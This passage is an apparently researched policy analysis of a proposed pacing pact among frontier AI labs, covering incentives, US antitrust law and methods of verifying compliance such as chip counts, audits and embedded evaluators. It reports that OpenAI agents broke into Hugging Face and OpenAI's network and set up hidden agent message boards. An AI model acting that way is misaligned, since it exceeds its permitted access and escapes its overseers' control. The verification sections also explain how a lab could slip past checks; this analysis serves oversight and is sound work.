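Without a law, the loss L has to come from the public, from a lab's customers and staff, or from the pact itself. Bad publicity is the easiest of these to arrange and probably the weakest. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* records how companies behaved when little else was at stake. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety policies, and four more joined them later. By METR's count, twelve companies had published one, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Public promises therefore do have some effect on the leading labs, although publishing a policy is a much smaller sacrifice than delaying a model.

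Customers are unlikely to put much pressure on a lab to comply. A lab that cheats may have the better product, and most buyers would not suffer the consequences of the risk it took. They might leave after an incident that exposed their own data, but they would be reacting to the incident rather than the cheating. Investors may even reward cheating. Axios reports that roughly 40% of the stock market is tied to expectations about AI. A company that announces a slowdown could therefore see its value fall, while one that cheats secretly could keep its value.

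Employees have more influence, because labs compete for a small number of researchers. Amodei says that many recruits joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that other companies became much more interested in it when candidates told them this. This is one executive's account of his own company, and it concerns rewards for good behaviour more than penalties for bad. Still, the July letter showed that many researchers care about pacing. In September Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced a resignation in protest at the race to self-improving AI, the Los Angeles Times reported. Staff can also expose a breach, which would raise p as well as L. But those who object most may leave early, and the remaining staff would then be less likely to object.

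The other members could also resume racing to punish a lab that cheats. In the first table, going from mutual pacing to mutual racing lowers each lab's payoff by 2. If one round of the game lasts a year, a year of renewed racing means a loss of 2, and cheating is no longer worthwhile once the chance of detection exceeds one half. If the race lasts three years, the loss is 6 and a chance of about 17% is enough. The honest labs may hesitate to carry out the threat, because they would lose as much as the cheat. The threat also does not deter a lab that expects its head start to be decisive.

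Contract penalties are the only part of L that the labs could set as high as they liked. If a secret head start were worth $10 billion and inspectors had a 50% chance of finding it, the penalty would have to exceed $20 billion. The labs could pay deposits in advance, so that no one had to collect from an unwilling company. However, Felstead warns that a court could treat the features that make a pact effective (commitments, verification and consequences for defection) as proof of an unlawful agreement between competitors.

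## Whether competitors may lawfully agree to slow down

Under the pact that Bores and colleagues requested, competitors would agree to develop their products more slowly. Antitrust law exists to stop companies from agreeing to restrict competition, and in the United States a good motive rarely excuses such an agreement.

### An agreement to produce less

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Almost any business contract restrains trade a little, so the Supreme Court has long applied the section only to unreasonable restraints, as Holland & Knight explain. Courts judge most agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing their benefits to competition against their harms. Price fixing, bid rigging, market division and output restrictions between competitors are normally illegal per se, so the companies lose once somebody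 proves the agreement, whatever their reasons for it. The main exception is a restriction necessary to a legitimate joint project.

*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) counts limits on a product's development, production or availability as output restrictions. In a typical case, cement makers agree to run their kilns at half capacity, and buyers competing for less cement pay more, even though nobody agreed on a price. Labs that agreed to hold back finished models for 90 days would likewise leave their customers with fewer models to choose from.

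Some designs fit the label less well. The AI Futures Project's fixed shares would reserve most computing power for outside customers, which could increase the supply of existing models and lower their price. But customers would wait longer for better models, and an agreement to innovate less is still a restraint of trade.

In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the Supreme Court said that courts ordinarily condemn output limits outright because such limits are so likely to harm competition. It applied the rule of reason anyway, because college football cannot exist unless the teams agree on some rules, but it still ruled against the NCAA's limits on televised games. Labs would struggle to use this exception because AI models can exist without a pact. They might have more success with another argument Felstead mentions, that courts should be slow to apply the per se rule to a kind of arrangement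 they have little experience with.

Only the Justice Department can bring criminal charges, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), state attorneys general and private parties can bring civil cases. In a criminal case the agreement itself is the offence, so prosecutors would not have to show that any lab had slowed down. Private parties can claim three times their proven loss, known as treble damages. Customers of the labs would find a loss hard to prove, because they would have to show when a delayed model would otherwise have come out and what it would have been worth to them. Still, years of litigation are expensive even for a company that wins.

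### Safety as a defence

The most troublesome precedent for a pact is *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). An engineering association had barred its members from competitive bidding because it said competing on price would lead to shoddy and dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected this defence as a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act" and held that companies cannot justify a restraint by arguing that competition itself is harmful. Congress decided in favour of competition when it passed the act, and an industry that wants an exception has to ask Congress for it.

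The argument for pacing has the same structure. Its supporters say that competition makes labs careless, so the labs should agree to compete less. Even if a lab escaped the per se rule, a court might have nothing to weigh in its favour. Holland & Knight also cite *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), in which a worthy cause again did not help the defendants. Lawyers who defended poor people in Washington had jointly refused new cases until the city raised their fees. The Court held the boycott illegal per se, although better pay might well have improved their clients' defence.

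Felstead suggests that a court might be more lenient towards a monitored pause triggered by a failed test, because the risks are catastrophic and fall largely on people who are not party to any transaction. The scale is different, but a collapsing bridge also kills people who never hired the engineer, and the Court did not ask how many lives were at stake.

A better defence would be that the pact improves the product. Customers cannot easily judge whether a model is safe, so a shared standard might make them more willing to buy, which counts as a benefit to competition under the rule of reason. This argument works for a safety test that every model must pass before release, but it is much less convincing for a cap on how fast the labs may advance.

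### Four versions of a pact

A lab's legal risk depends on the form of the pact. Felstead applied Section 1 to the four versions of Alaga and Schuett's scheme, which calls for a pause when a model fails a safety test.

A lab that pauses on its own takes little antitrust risk, because a violation of Section 1 of the Sherman Act requires an agreement. Several labs can also pause at about the same time without agreeing to do so. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that rivals do not conspire merely by watching one another and behaving alike. Anthropic could likewise admit embedded evaluators without consulting its competitors.

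The law is less clear on conditional offers. Anthropic had written in June that it expected to slow down if others verifiably did. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed variations of the proposal within hours of Amodei's September essay. Nobody had named any terms, so this would be hard to call an agreement. But if one lab announced a 90-day delay on condition that its rivals matched it, and they all did, a plaintiff could argue that the labs had made and accepted an offer in public. The FTC can also act against "unfair methods of competition" under its own statute, which does not require an agreement.

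In the version with a common auditor, each lab signs a separate contract with the auditor. The lab promises to pause if its own model fails, which is much like paying for product certification. It also promises to pause if a competitor's model fails, and this second promise creates the legal problem because one company's result then restricts another company's output. Courts can treat separate contracts with the same partner as a single agreement if each company signed because it expected the others to. Felstead still considers this version more defensible than a direct agreement, especially if the auditor is independent and the tests leave it no discretion. An auditor could also limit what competitors learn about one another. A lab that told its rivals directly about a failed test might reveal when it had planned to release the model, and sharing release dates can be a problem in itself.

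A formal agreement between the labs carries the most risk, since a court could see it as a plain promise between rivals to supply less. The legislators' proposal falls into this category, and even its name, the Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework, refers to an agreement, which is the element a plaintiff would have to prove. Careful drafting would reduce the risk only to a limited extent. Holland & Knight contrast a promise to slow capability development collectively with a promise to invest jointly in safety research while each lab sets its own timetable. The second is much safer, but only because it doesn't commit the labs to slowing down.

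If a statute required the labs to pause, the problem would largely disappear, because companies that obey the law are not conspiring.

Felstead's warning that the terms that make a pact effective are also evidence of an agreement applies to the versions between these extremes. Plaintiffs struggle to prove that members of a secret cartel agreed, because the members usually avoid putting anything in writing. The labs' written commitments would set out the terms, their notices would show one lab's test result stopping another lab's work, and the verifier would have a record of who complied. If the contract included a penalty of billions of dollars, large enough to deter cheating, the labs could not credibly claim that they had only a loose understanding.

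This conflict is most serious if the labs are in a prisoner's dilemma and need penalties to keep them from racing. In an assurance game, each lab could set its own limits, let outside evaluators report on them and watch its rivals do the same. That would provide much of the reassurance of an agreement without any promise between competitors, although every lab would have to remain free to change its limits.

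### Ways round the problem

Labs that want more than this have several legal routes, which differ mainly in whether they stop lawsuits by people outside the federal government.

| Route | Who acts | Could it cover a slowdown? | What risk remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business review letter | Justice Department, at the companies' request | Yes, for the terms described in the request | State and private lawsuits; the department may change its mind |
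| Agency guidelines | Justice Department and FTC | Yes, if the agencies choose to include it | State and private lawsuits; a later administration may withdraw them |
| National Cooperative Research and Production Act, as it stands | Companies notify both agencies | No, only joint research and testing | Lawsuits under the rule of reason, with single damages |
| Defense Production Act, section 708 | President | Possibly, if the pact serves national defence | Lawsuits over anything outside the approved agreement |
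| Exemption, or "waiver" | Congress | Yes, if the wording covers limits as well as talks | Lawsuits over anything outside the wording |
| Legal duty to slow down | Congress | Yes | Lawsuits over side deals that go beyond the duty |

A business review letter is the quickest way to get an answer about a specific pact. The companies describe their plan, and the Justice Department replies that it does not presently intend to challenge it, that it will sue, or that it declines to say. Even a favourable reply describes only a present intention and gives no immunity. Felstead suspects that labs have not tried this because a refusal to say would leave them less certain than before and might invite an investigation. It would still make sense for companies to draft the terms of a MAP Framework, ask for a letter and wait for the reply before putting any of the terms into effect.

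Guidelines would help more companies at once. Until late 2024, federal guidelines from 2000 described "safety zones" for collaborations that antitrust agencies would not normally challenge. One covered groups with a combined market share of 20% or less, and another covered joint research where at least three independent rival efforts remained. Neither would have helped the frontier labs, because a pact that includes all of them leaves no independent rivals. According to ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026), the Biden administration withdrew the guidelines at the end of its term, saying they no longer provided reliable guidance.

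In February 2026, the two agencies asked for public comments on a replacement. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, urged them to create safe harbours for joint work on AI safety and cybersecurity. The comment period closed in May, and the agencies had issued nothing as of July, according to aicentral's *The “Safety” Cartel*.

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to judge joint research under the rule of reason. Companies that notify the agencies are also liable only for actual damages, not treble damages. Labs could probably use the act to design tests together or compare measures of a model's robustness. But the act excludes agreements that restrict how members market or provide their products, and agreements that restrict a member's other research except to protect proprietary information. It would therefore not cover a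 joint release delay or a cap on training. Felstead proposes amending the act to allow pauses that demonstrably reduce a risk, provided the labs agree on them through a transparent, time-limited and reviewable process.

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 exempts companies from antitrust law when they exchange information about cyber threats or help one another deal with them. The Law Reform Institute has drafted a similar exemption for "information or assistance" about risks from frontier models. Felstead likes the idea, but a promise to stop training is neither information nor assistance in any ordinary sense, so labs would need broader wording for a pact.

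Section 708 of the Defense Production Act is the closest thing to a waiver that the executive branch could grant under existing law. It gives companies a defence against antitrust claims when they carry out a voluntary agreement that the president has approved for national defence. To approve a slowdown agreement, the president would have to accept that slower AI development makes the country safer, and House Speaker Mike Johnson had argued the opposite.

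Felstead considers a legal duty to slow down the cleanest solution and the least likely in the near term. The labs can at least campaign for one together without fear of antitrust law, because the Supreme Court has held since 1961 that competitors may jointly lobby for legislation even if it would restrict competition. In November, Amodei proposed five elements that such legislation should contain at a minimum, according to thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

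### What the states could supply

State legislators cannot make a pact lawful by asking for it. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies accused of fixing prices argued that federal officials had known about their scheme and gone along with it. The Supreme Court held that this gave them no immunity because they had not used the procedure Congress had set for obtaining it. A joint statement by five state legislators would not give the labs immunity either. Official encouragement alone would also not protect limits that the labs agreed among themselves after signing the White House Accord, the voluntary commitments of 29 September.

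A state law could do much more to protect an agreement to slow down from antitrust law. In *Parker v. Brown* (1943), the Supreme Court upheld a California programme that kept part of the raisin crop off the market to support prices. Growers who arranged this privately would probably have broken the Sherman Act, but the act does not apply to restraints that a state imposes as its own policy. Later decisions added that the state must clearly express the policy and actively supervise the companies that carry it out.

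California, New York or Illinois could in principle authorise a pacing agreement by statute and give an agency the power to review its terms. Their existing frontier laws do not do this, and a court would be unlikely to read a company's duty to follow its own safety framework as a policy of replacing competition with coordination. A new law would also have to survive any federal preemption, and governors have been reluctant to sign stricter bills.

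An agreement to slow down could also violate state antitrust law. California's Cartwright Act, for example, covers agreements to limit or reduce production. Each legislature could exempt safety pacts from its own state's antitrust law, but other states' laws and the Sherman Act would still apply. Only Congress can change how all of these laws apply at once, as it did in the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which also governs claims under similar state laws.

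State attorneys general can sue without federal permission, either under their own states' laws or under federal law on behalf of their residents. They had recently disagreed with federal enforcers over several large mergers, according to The National Law Review's *DOJ Antitrust Division Defers to State Attorneys General*. The Justice Department settled its monopoly case against Live Nation, the owner of Ticketmaster, but a group of states continued the case. A federal jury then found that the company had broken the law, as Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026) reported in April. States could likewise sue a lab and win even if it had a favorable letter from the department.

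Antitrust enforcers already scrutinize pacts with a public purpose. Mayer Brown's *Proceed With Caution* (2026), a review of antitrust risks for chemicals and metals companies, describes how the FTC, the Justice Department and state attorneys general have challenged joint environmental initiatives that might raise prices or reduce output. The European Union is more permissive, accepting that many such agreements fall outside its ban on cartels. Labs that sell worldwide would need to comply with both sets of rules.

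### The argument over a waiver

The legislators had not addressed antitrust law, but Amodei raised it publicly nine days later. He called some useful forms of coordination "legally challenging" and asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", The Indian Express reported.

The most hostile official response came from FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, who said on 15 September that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek new regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) noted that Ferguson was giving a personal opinion and had not named Anthropic. According to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, he also said that the combination "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that established companies would be protecting themselves from new competitors.

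Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, said on the same day that the company had been working on AI risks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. He saw no need for a waiver to talk about safety and pointed to aviation, where competitors have long cooperated on safety. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, agreed that genuine cooperation on safety needs no exemption because the law does not forbid it.

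Stanley Woodward, the division's current head, was more welcoming than Ferguson. On 17 September, Woodward offered a meeting to any frontier lab with a concern and said none had asked for one. Perfil reported in *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA* that the administration was considering whether to update its guidance on sharing cybersecurity information to cover AI. Three weeks later, Koenig (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about an exemption for a coordinated slowdown. Koenig called the exemption "broad", whereas Amodei had asked for a narrow one.

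Much of this disagreement comes from confusing sharing safety information with agreeing on the pace of development. Labs can already tell each other about a new way of attacking models or a failed safeguard with little legal risk, so Lehane and Kanter are right about safety talks. But the existing cybersecurity guidance, from 2014, covers technical information about threats and, as Mondaq points out, does not settle whether competitors may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases. Amodei's wording also blurred this distinction, because a waiver for "conversations" would let the labs discuss limits but not adopt them.

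The U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked a panel of antitrust experts this question and published their answers on 17 November in *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance would be useful. Several suggested business review letters, and one recalled a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another warned that agencies lack the authority and expertise to weigh competition against safety, and that the *Professional Engineers* decision arguably forbids it. The Chamber, a business lobby, published neither names nor vote counts, so the survey is a weak measure of expert opinion. The answers do show that companies still lacked guidance ten weeks after the legislators' call.

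Guidance, the remedy the experts prefer, may be enough for joint testing and shared warnings. A pact with binding limits needs more, because guidance does not bind the states or private plaintiffs, though a court may find it persuasive. With guidance alone, members of the legislators' proposed pact would still be exposed to state and private lawsuits, which they would have most reason to fear.

### Whether pacing protects the leaders

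Some critics oppose any antitrust waiver for the labs, arguing that slowing down would suit them commercially. *Silicon Valley shouldn’t self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says* (Karadeglia and Lord, 2026) reported that Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accepted that the risks are real but wanted the public and governments to lead. He objected to a few "commercially aligned companies behind an antitrust waiver" writing the rules for such an important technology. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the request for an exemption a "ruse". *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* (PYMNTS) reported that smaller technology firms and some lawmakers also feared a waiver would strengthen the largest companies.

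The leading labs could profit from a slowdown. Each new generation of models is expensive to train and makes the previous one less valuable. If all the leading labs waited a year longer between generations, each could sell its current model for longer and put off spending on the next. The company in front would gain the most. Karpf argues that this is Anthropic, which had just had two profitable quarters in a row. These gains do not show that Amodei is insincere, but the labs would benefit even if nobody believed in the danger, which is why enforcers distrust such agreements.

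A purely private pact, however, would be a poor way to keep smaller companies out, because it would slow only its members and give an outsider such as Cohere more time to catch up. The leaders would need a way to impose the limits on everyone else, so Ferguson's objection to regulation combined with an exemption is more serious than an objection to pacing alone. The American Conservative warns that only established, wealthy companies could easily afford to comply with such rules.

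Control over safety tests could have a similar effect. aicentral observes that a company that helps set a safety threshold also influences when a competitor's model may reach the market. Safety projects can also bring commercial advantages. Members of Project Glasswing, a consortium Anthropic set up to look for vulnerabilities in critical infrastructure, got exclusive access to a model Anthropic described as far more capable than any available to the public.

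The terms of a pact could remove much of this danger. Its limits could apply only above a high threshold of computing power, which would spare smaller firms. Any developer that reached the threshold could join on the same terms as the founders. A body with no stake in any lab could set the tests, and an expiry date would force the members to justify renewing the pact. The legislators asked for none of these protections.

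## How outsiders could check compliance

The legislators asked for a pact that is "independently verifiable". This requires that its promises be specific enough for a lab to clearly break them, that labs keep evidence of what they did, and that outsiders can tell whether the evidence is genuine.

Outsiders can check whether a lab has kept to an agreed limit mostly by examining its records, and a thorough check can settle the question. It is harder to establish whether a lab reports its incidents honestly, because the checker has to find what the lab left out. According to Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development*, Reuters reported in September that rogue OpenAI agents had turned a German website into a message board for other agents and that company officials had kept this quiet. Outsiders could not have learned of this from the incident reports OpenAI chose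 to publish.

Deciding whether safety research has advanced far enough to end the pact requires judgement. Scher and Thiergart (2024) warned in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that the science of testing models is at an early stage, so outsiders may be unable to confirm many important properties of a model even with full access to it. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) added in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that proof of a low score on a risk test does not show that the test covers the right risk. A checker can therefore confirm that a lab has passed a checkpoint, but the pact's writers have to decide whether the checkpoint is good enough.

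### Evaluators, auditors and employees

Embedded evaluators would have the broadest view of a lab. Anthropic promised them permanent access (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*). Amodei wrote that they would check a lab's practices "at the level of nuts and bolts" and help assess both its training methods and its finished models (quoted in The Indian Express). According to Holland & Knight, he compared them to the federal supervisors who work inside large American banks, with broad access to data, processes and staff. Because they would always be present, evaluators could learn of an incident as it unfolds and compare it with what the lab later reports.

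A lab that let in outside evaluators would give up a good deal of secrecy. The evaluators would learn about unreleased models, training methods and release dates, and their accounts on the lab's systems would give a thief or a spy another way in. An organisation with evaluators in several labs would also have to keep each lab's plans secret from the others.

Evaluators with employee-like access can also learn at most what employees can find out. OpenAI's staff did not know for about a week that the company's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Evaluators could miss similar incidents, and any project that nobody mentions to them.

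The comparison with banks is weakest on authority. Bank supervisors work for the government, and a bank cannot remove them. A lab can remove evaluators it has invited at any time, unless the pact makes doing so a breach.

Periodic audits are less intrusive because the lab shows fewer secrets to fewer people. Auditors come for a limited time, read policies and records, interview staff and test a sample of decisions. They can conclude that the lab followed its rules in the cases they checked. But a lab can prepare for a visit, and if audits are yearly, as Illinois will require, a six-month limit could begin and end between two of them.

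The Institute for Security and Technology found another weakness in the audits that OpenAI proposed in June for a federal law. A lab would write its own safety framework, report on it and decide what to withhold from the public. The auditor would check whether the lab followed the framework, but not whether the report was complete or the redactions were justified. The institute wanted labs to file an unredacted version with a regulator, and someone to rule on disputed redactions. A private pact has no regulator, so its auditor would have to receive the unredacted reports and settle the disputes.

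Employees may know of breaches that visiting inspectors would miss, and they can tell the inspectors where to look for proof. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes one of the methods closest to being ready, because they need no new technology. If a programme is confidential and covers only suspected breaches, the lab reveals few secrets.

A lack of whistleblower reports is weak evidence of compliance, because whether anyone comes forward depends on how many people know about a breach and how loyal they are to one another. A large training run currently involves many people, which makes a report more likely, but fewer will know about a run as AI agents take over more of the work.

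Employees who report breaches also need protection from retaliation. OpenAI's proposal would protect those who report severe risks, safety failures, critical incidents or violations of law, but the institute points out that it leaves these categories too vague for a retaliation lawsuit. Exceeding a voluntary limit may not fall into any of them, so the labs would have to promise in the pact not to punish staff who report a breach.

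### Counting chips and checking their work

A limit on computing power allows more exact checks. Baker and colleagues, who reviewed earlier research and interviewed 18 experts, say the checker has to confirm both that the lab used its declared computing power as it claims and that it has no undeclared computing power. They cover only projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months, so small firms and most academic work would be exempt.

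Scher and Thiergart would track chips to find undeclared computing power, because few companies make them. A secret data centre can be hard to detect, and a lab can spread one training run over several sites. Inspectors would visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. They could start immediately and would learn how much computing power a lab has, but they would learn nothing about its models. They might also miss chips that the lab rents from a company outside the pact.

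Chips could also prove their location by answering signals from servers around the world, since the response time shows roughly how far away a chip is. This would spare the lab some visits. But anyone who extracted a chip's secret key could fake its location.

An inspector who knows where the chips are still has to find out what they are used for. In "compute accounting", the lab keeps a register of the jobs its chips run, and the inspector tests whether the register is accurate. One way is to rerun part of a declared job and compare the results. This gives strong evidence, but it requires the lab's code and data, and a data centre that both sides trust not to leak them.

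Electricity readings reveal much less. They show how hard the chips are working, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that inspectors could use them to tell training from other work if a lab tried to disguise it. They see more promise in restricting the connections between groups of chips. For example, 128 chips could have fast links to one another but very slow links to the outside. The group could still run a model that answers customers' questions in text, but it could not efficiently join other groups in a large training run. Inspectors would need access to the building but not to the code.

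Unlike a chip count, training records let a checker work out how much computing power a run used, whether it continued from an earlier model, and whether the model a lab submits for testing is the one it uses. These records include the code, settings, data and saved versions of a model. To check compliance with a limit on AI-assisted research, the checker would also need records of how staff use models.

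Training records are also among a lab's most valuable secrets. A chip with a secure area could help protect them by running only software that both sides have approved and keeping each side's data hidden from the other. Scher and Thiergart expected simple versions soon, but thought that existing chips might not withstand an attack by a well-resourced government. The records cover only the runs a lab discloses, so the checker still has to count chips.

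Much of the equipment that would protect secrets is not ready. Baker and colleagues describe six approaches that could each verify compliance once fully developed. Three use hardware: security features inside chips, devices that intercept the data passing between chips, and sensors such as power meters. The other three are whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. Baker and colleagues expect that cheats could get round the hardware until researchers make substantial progress.

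One device for checking compliance is a tamper-resistant processor that sits beside an AI chip and checks its work. Scher and Thiergart estimated that engineers could design and test it in less than two years and then add it to existing chips. They thought the vast majority of the methods they reviewed needed years of research first.

Both papers, however, assume that a government is trying to cheat. American companies in a pact would have fewer means of cheating, because they have no spy agencies and cannot close a border to inspectors. Scher and Thiergart point out that physical access can often substitute for missing technology. Counting chips, reading logs and interviewing staff may therefore be enough to verify the pact the legislators wanted, if the labs accept the loss of secrecy.

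### A limit for six months

Suppose, using invented figures, that a lab promises no training run will exceed 10^27 operations from 1 January to 30 June. It has a million chips, and each performs 5 × 10^14 useful operations a second, or 1.8 × 10^18 an hour. A run at the limit would take about 556 million chip-hours. The lab has about 4.3 billion chip-hours over the 181 days, so a run that broke the limit would need at least about 13% of them.

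The checker only needs to confirm that more than 87% of the chip-hours went to permitted work, because too few would then remain for a violation. Scher and Thiergart expect a data centre to make this argument. The threshold depends on how fast the chips can work. If the lab could secretly run them twice as efficiently, a forbidden run would need only about 6% of the hours, so the checker should assume the highest speed the chips can reach.

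Several records would help to confirm that the lab kept its promise.

| Record | What it helps to confirm | What could be missed |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase and rental records, compared with a physical count | The lab has a million chips and no more | Chips held through another company |
| Register of jobs | Which job ran on which chips, and for how long | False entries |
| Electricity readings | Chips that the lab declared idle were idle | Training disguised as other work |
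| Customers' bills and usage | Chips that the lab assigned to customers served them | Fake customers |
| Training logs and saved models | The size of each run, and whether it continued an earlier one | Runs that the lab never declared |
| Staff interviews | The register matches what people worked on | A secret that few people share |

The records are most useful together. If each chip and its cooling draw 1.5 kilowatts, a run at the limit uses about 830 gigawatt-hours. That would stand out if the lab had declared those chips idle, but not if it had declared that they were serving customers. In that case, the checker would have to compare the register with the customers' bills.

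A lab could pass all these checks and still have a much more capable model in June. It has enough chip-hours for seven runs just below the limit, and each could build on what the lab learned from the last. If its researchers also learned to get the same result from half the computing power, a run at the limit in June would match a January run with twice as much computing power. At that rate, a run at the limit after 18 months would match a January run with eight times as much. The lab could also stop a run just below the limit on 30 June and continue it the next day.

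Scher and Thiergart count better algorithms among the core difficulties of verification. The AI Futures Project proposes measuring capabilities as well as computing power, partly with private tests that labs cannot prepare for, and adjusting the limits on computing power based on the results. Outsiders would need access to models that the lab uses only internally. A sharp rise in scores would show the pact's members that their limit was too loose, though it would not prove that a lab had cheated.

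### Six days at OpenAI

METR and Redwood Research's inquiry into the Hugging Face incident is a useful test of outside access, because OpenAI had promised openness and the public was watching. Three investigators and OpenAI agreed on 29 July to a two-day visit. Wijk and colleagues started with about 285 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning. OpenAI had selected these transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion.

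After they pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back for two days on 5 August and another two on 15 August. On the last visit it gave them 1,196 transcripts from a broader search, some of which they already had. If the inquiry had ended on schedule, they would have seen only about a fifth of the transcripts they eventually reviewed.

OpenAI gave the investigators much more than companies usually show outsiders. It provided transcripts containing the agents' full reasoning and 1.2 million entries from the agents' main message board. The investigators also questioned nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, but they could ask for more data and received it several times. They also could not run the research model behind most of the attack. OpenAI said it had blocked its own researchers from using that model too.

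OpenAI set the period for the inquiry, from 26 June to 13 July, though nearly all the data came from 7 July or later. This period excluded the agents' first messages during training in May and their later break-in to OpenAI's network. The two sides agreed on seven questions, one of which OpenAI asked for. The agreement left out how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, how well the safeguards worked and how good OpenAI's own investigation was.

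According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR thinks a proper investigation must let outside experts run the models involved and analyse their training data. The inquiry at OpenAI did not include either step.

OpenAI also used its right to redact the report. It could not remove the general scope and terms of the work, but it cut details of how it had trained and used the research model and allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. The investigators also knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders again. They admitted that this affected some of their drafting and editing decisions, but they stood by their conclusions.

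The report appeared on the forum LessWrong as *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior*, and readers there argued about whether to call it independent. One refused to because OpenAI could edit the text and decide whom to invite next time. That reader wanted investigators to have the access and editorial freedom of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American plane crashes. Another thought the report was limited but much better than the company's account alone. Both points are fair. OpenAI's own report left out the exact instructions it had given the agents, as Forlini noted, but the outside investigators had a question about those instructions on their list.

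The same terms would not work for checking whether a lab is keeping to a limit. A lab that sets the dates can leave out the weeks when it broke the limit, and investigators who need an invitation to return cannot follow up a suspicion. OpenAI was cooperating over an incident it had already admitted, but a lab that had cheated would have a strong reason to keep the visit to two days.

### Who chooses and pays the checker

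Few organisations could do this work. The Institute for Security and Technology wrote in June that no real pool of qualified auditors for frontier AI existed, and there was little sign of one by autumn. Between 20 October and 5 November, METR published reviews of two parts of an Anthropic risk report and the results of a three-week test of OpenAI's internal monitoring, carried out by one METR employee and one from Redwood Research. Holland & Knight also name METR as an example of the embedded evaluators Amodei has in mind. If every lab relied on the same small organisation, compliance would become hard to check as soon as that organisation ran out of staff or fell out with one of the labs.

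Auditors paid by the companies they assess have a reason to be lenient if they want to keep the client. METR partly avoids this problem by taking no payment for such assessments, although it accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for the Hugging Face inquiry. It is still only partly independent, because it depends on the labs for access and a lab can decline to invite it back.

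The institute suggests changing auditors regularly and having someone other than the lab select them. It also asks why private firms should do the job at all. Governments usually turn to private assessors when there is too much work for officials, but there are only about five frontier labs. Government assessors could start sooner and would not depend on the labs for income. But they would have to come mostly from the labs, because hardly anyone else has the expertise. The institute therefore recommends conflict-of-interest rules and a waiting period for people who move between the labs and government.

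Others are more comfortable leaving such matters to the companies. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (2026), Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, welcomed a voluntary document from the White House and leading AI companies as "in many ways a positive step" towards self-regulation, though it left some questions unanswered. Letting companies choose their own auditors has practical advantages. A company can hire one without waiting for Congress, choose a firm that understands its systems, and share more confidential information with people it trusts. But it can also choose the firm least likely to find fault.

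A coalition of 20 organisations and five individuals took the opposite view in a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). They demanded that audits of AI models be "both mandatory and conducted independently". They argued that companies disclose only what they choose to when transparency is voluntary, and that the companies had not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models. The groups ranged from Consumer Reports to the conservative-leaning Institute for Family Studies.

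Alex Bores also signed, 13 days after calling on the labs to make a voluntary pact. The two positions are compatible because the legislators had said the pact should not replace government action.

The coalition did not explain who should select or pay the auditors, and a law requiring audits does not settle that. Illinois will require audits but lets each lab hire its own auditor. Still, the coalition has the better argument when it comes to a pact, because a lab has little reason to hold back when an auditor says its rival is complying if the rival chose the auditor and can dismiss it. The labs could solve this without a law by paying into a common fund and having a board that none of them controls choose the auditors.

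The checker also has to be allowed to publish, because a private assessment may improve a lab's conduct but cannot reassure its competitors. OpenAI used both private and published reviews in August. According to its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the security firm CrowdStrike was one of the outside advisers that helped the company validate its key findings, while METR and Redwood Research published their own report.

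Wijk and colleagues partly addressed the problem of redactions by stating at the top of their report whether OpenAI had removed anything important without a note in the text. A pact could go further and guarantee the checker one statement that the lab cannot edit: the lab kept to the limit, broke it, or did not provide enough evidence to tell. Such a statement would reveal almost nothing about the lab's models or plans. It would also discourage labs from withholding evidence if the members agreed to treat a lack of evidence as a breach. Baker and colleagues point to a precedent in nuclear non-proliferation, where a refusal to cooperate with inspectors can count as a sign of a violation.

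## What companies and governments did next

No frontier lab appears to have replied publicly to the five legislators, and by early December none had announced a jointly negotiated pact. OpenAI and Anthropic each held back some training that autumn, and six companies signed safety promises at the White House.

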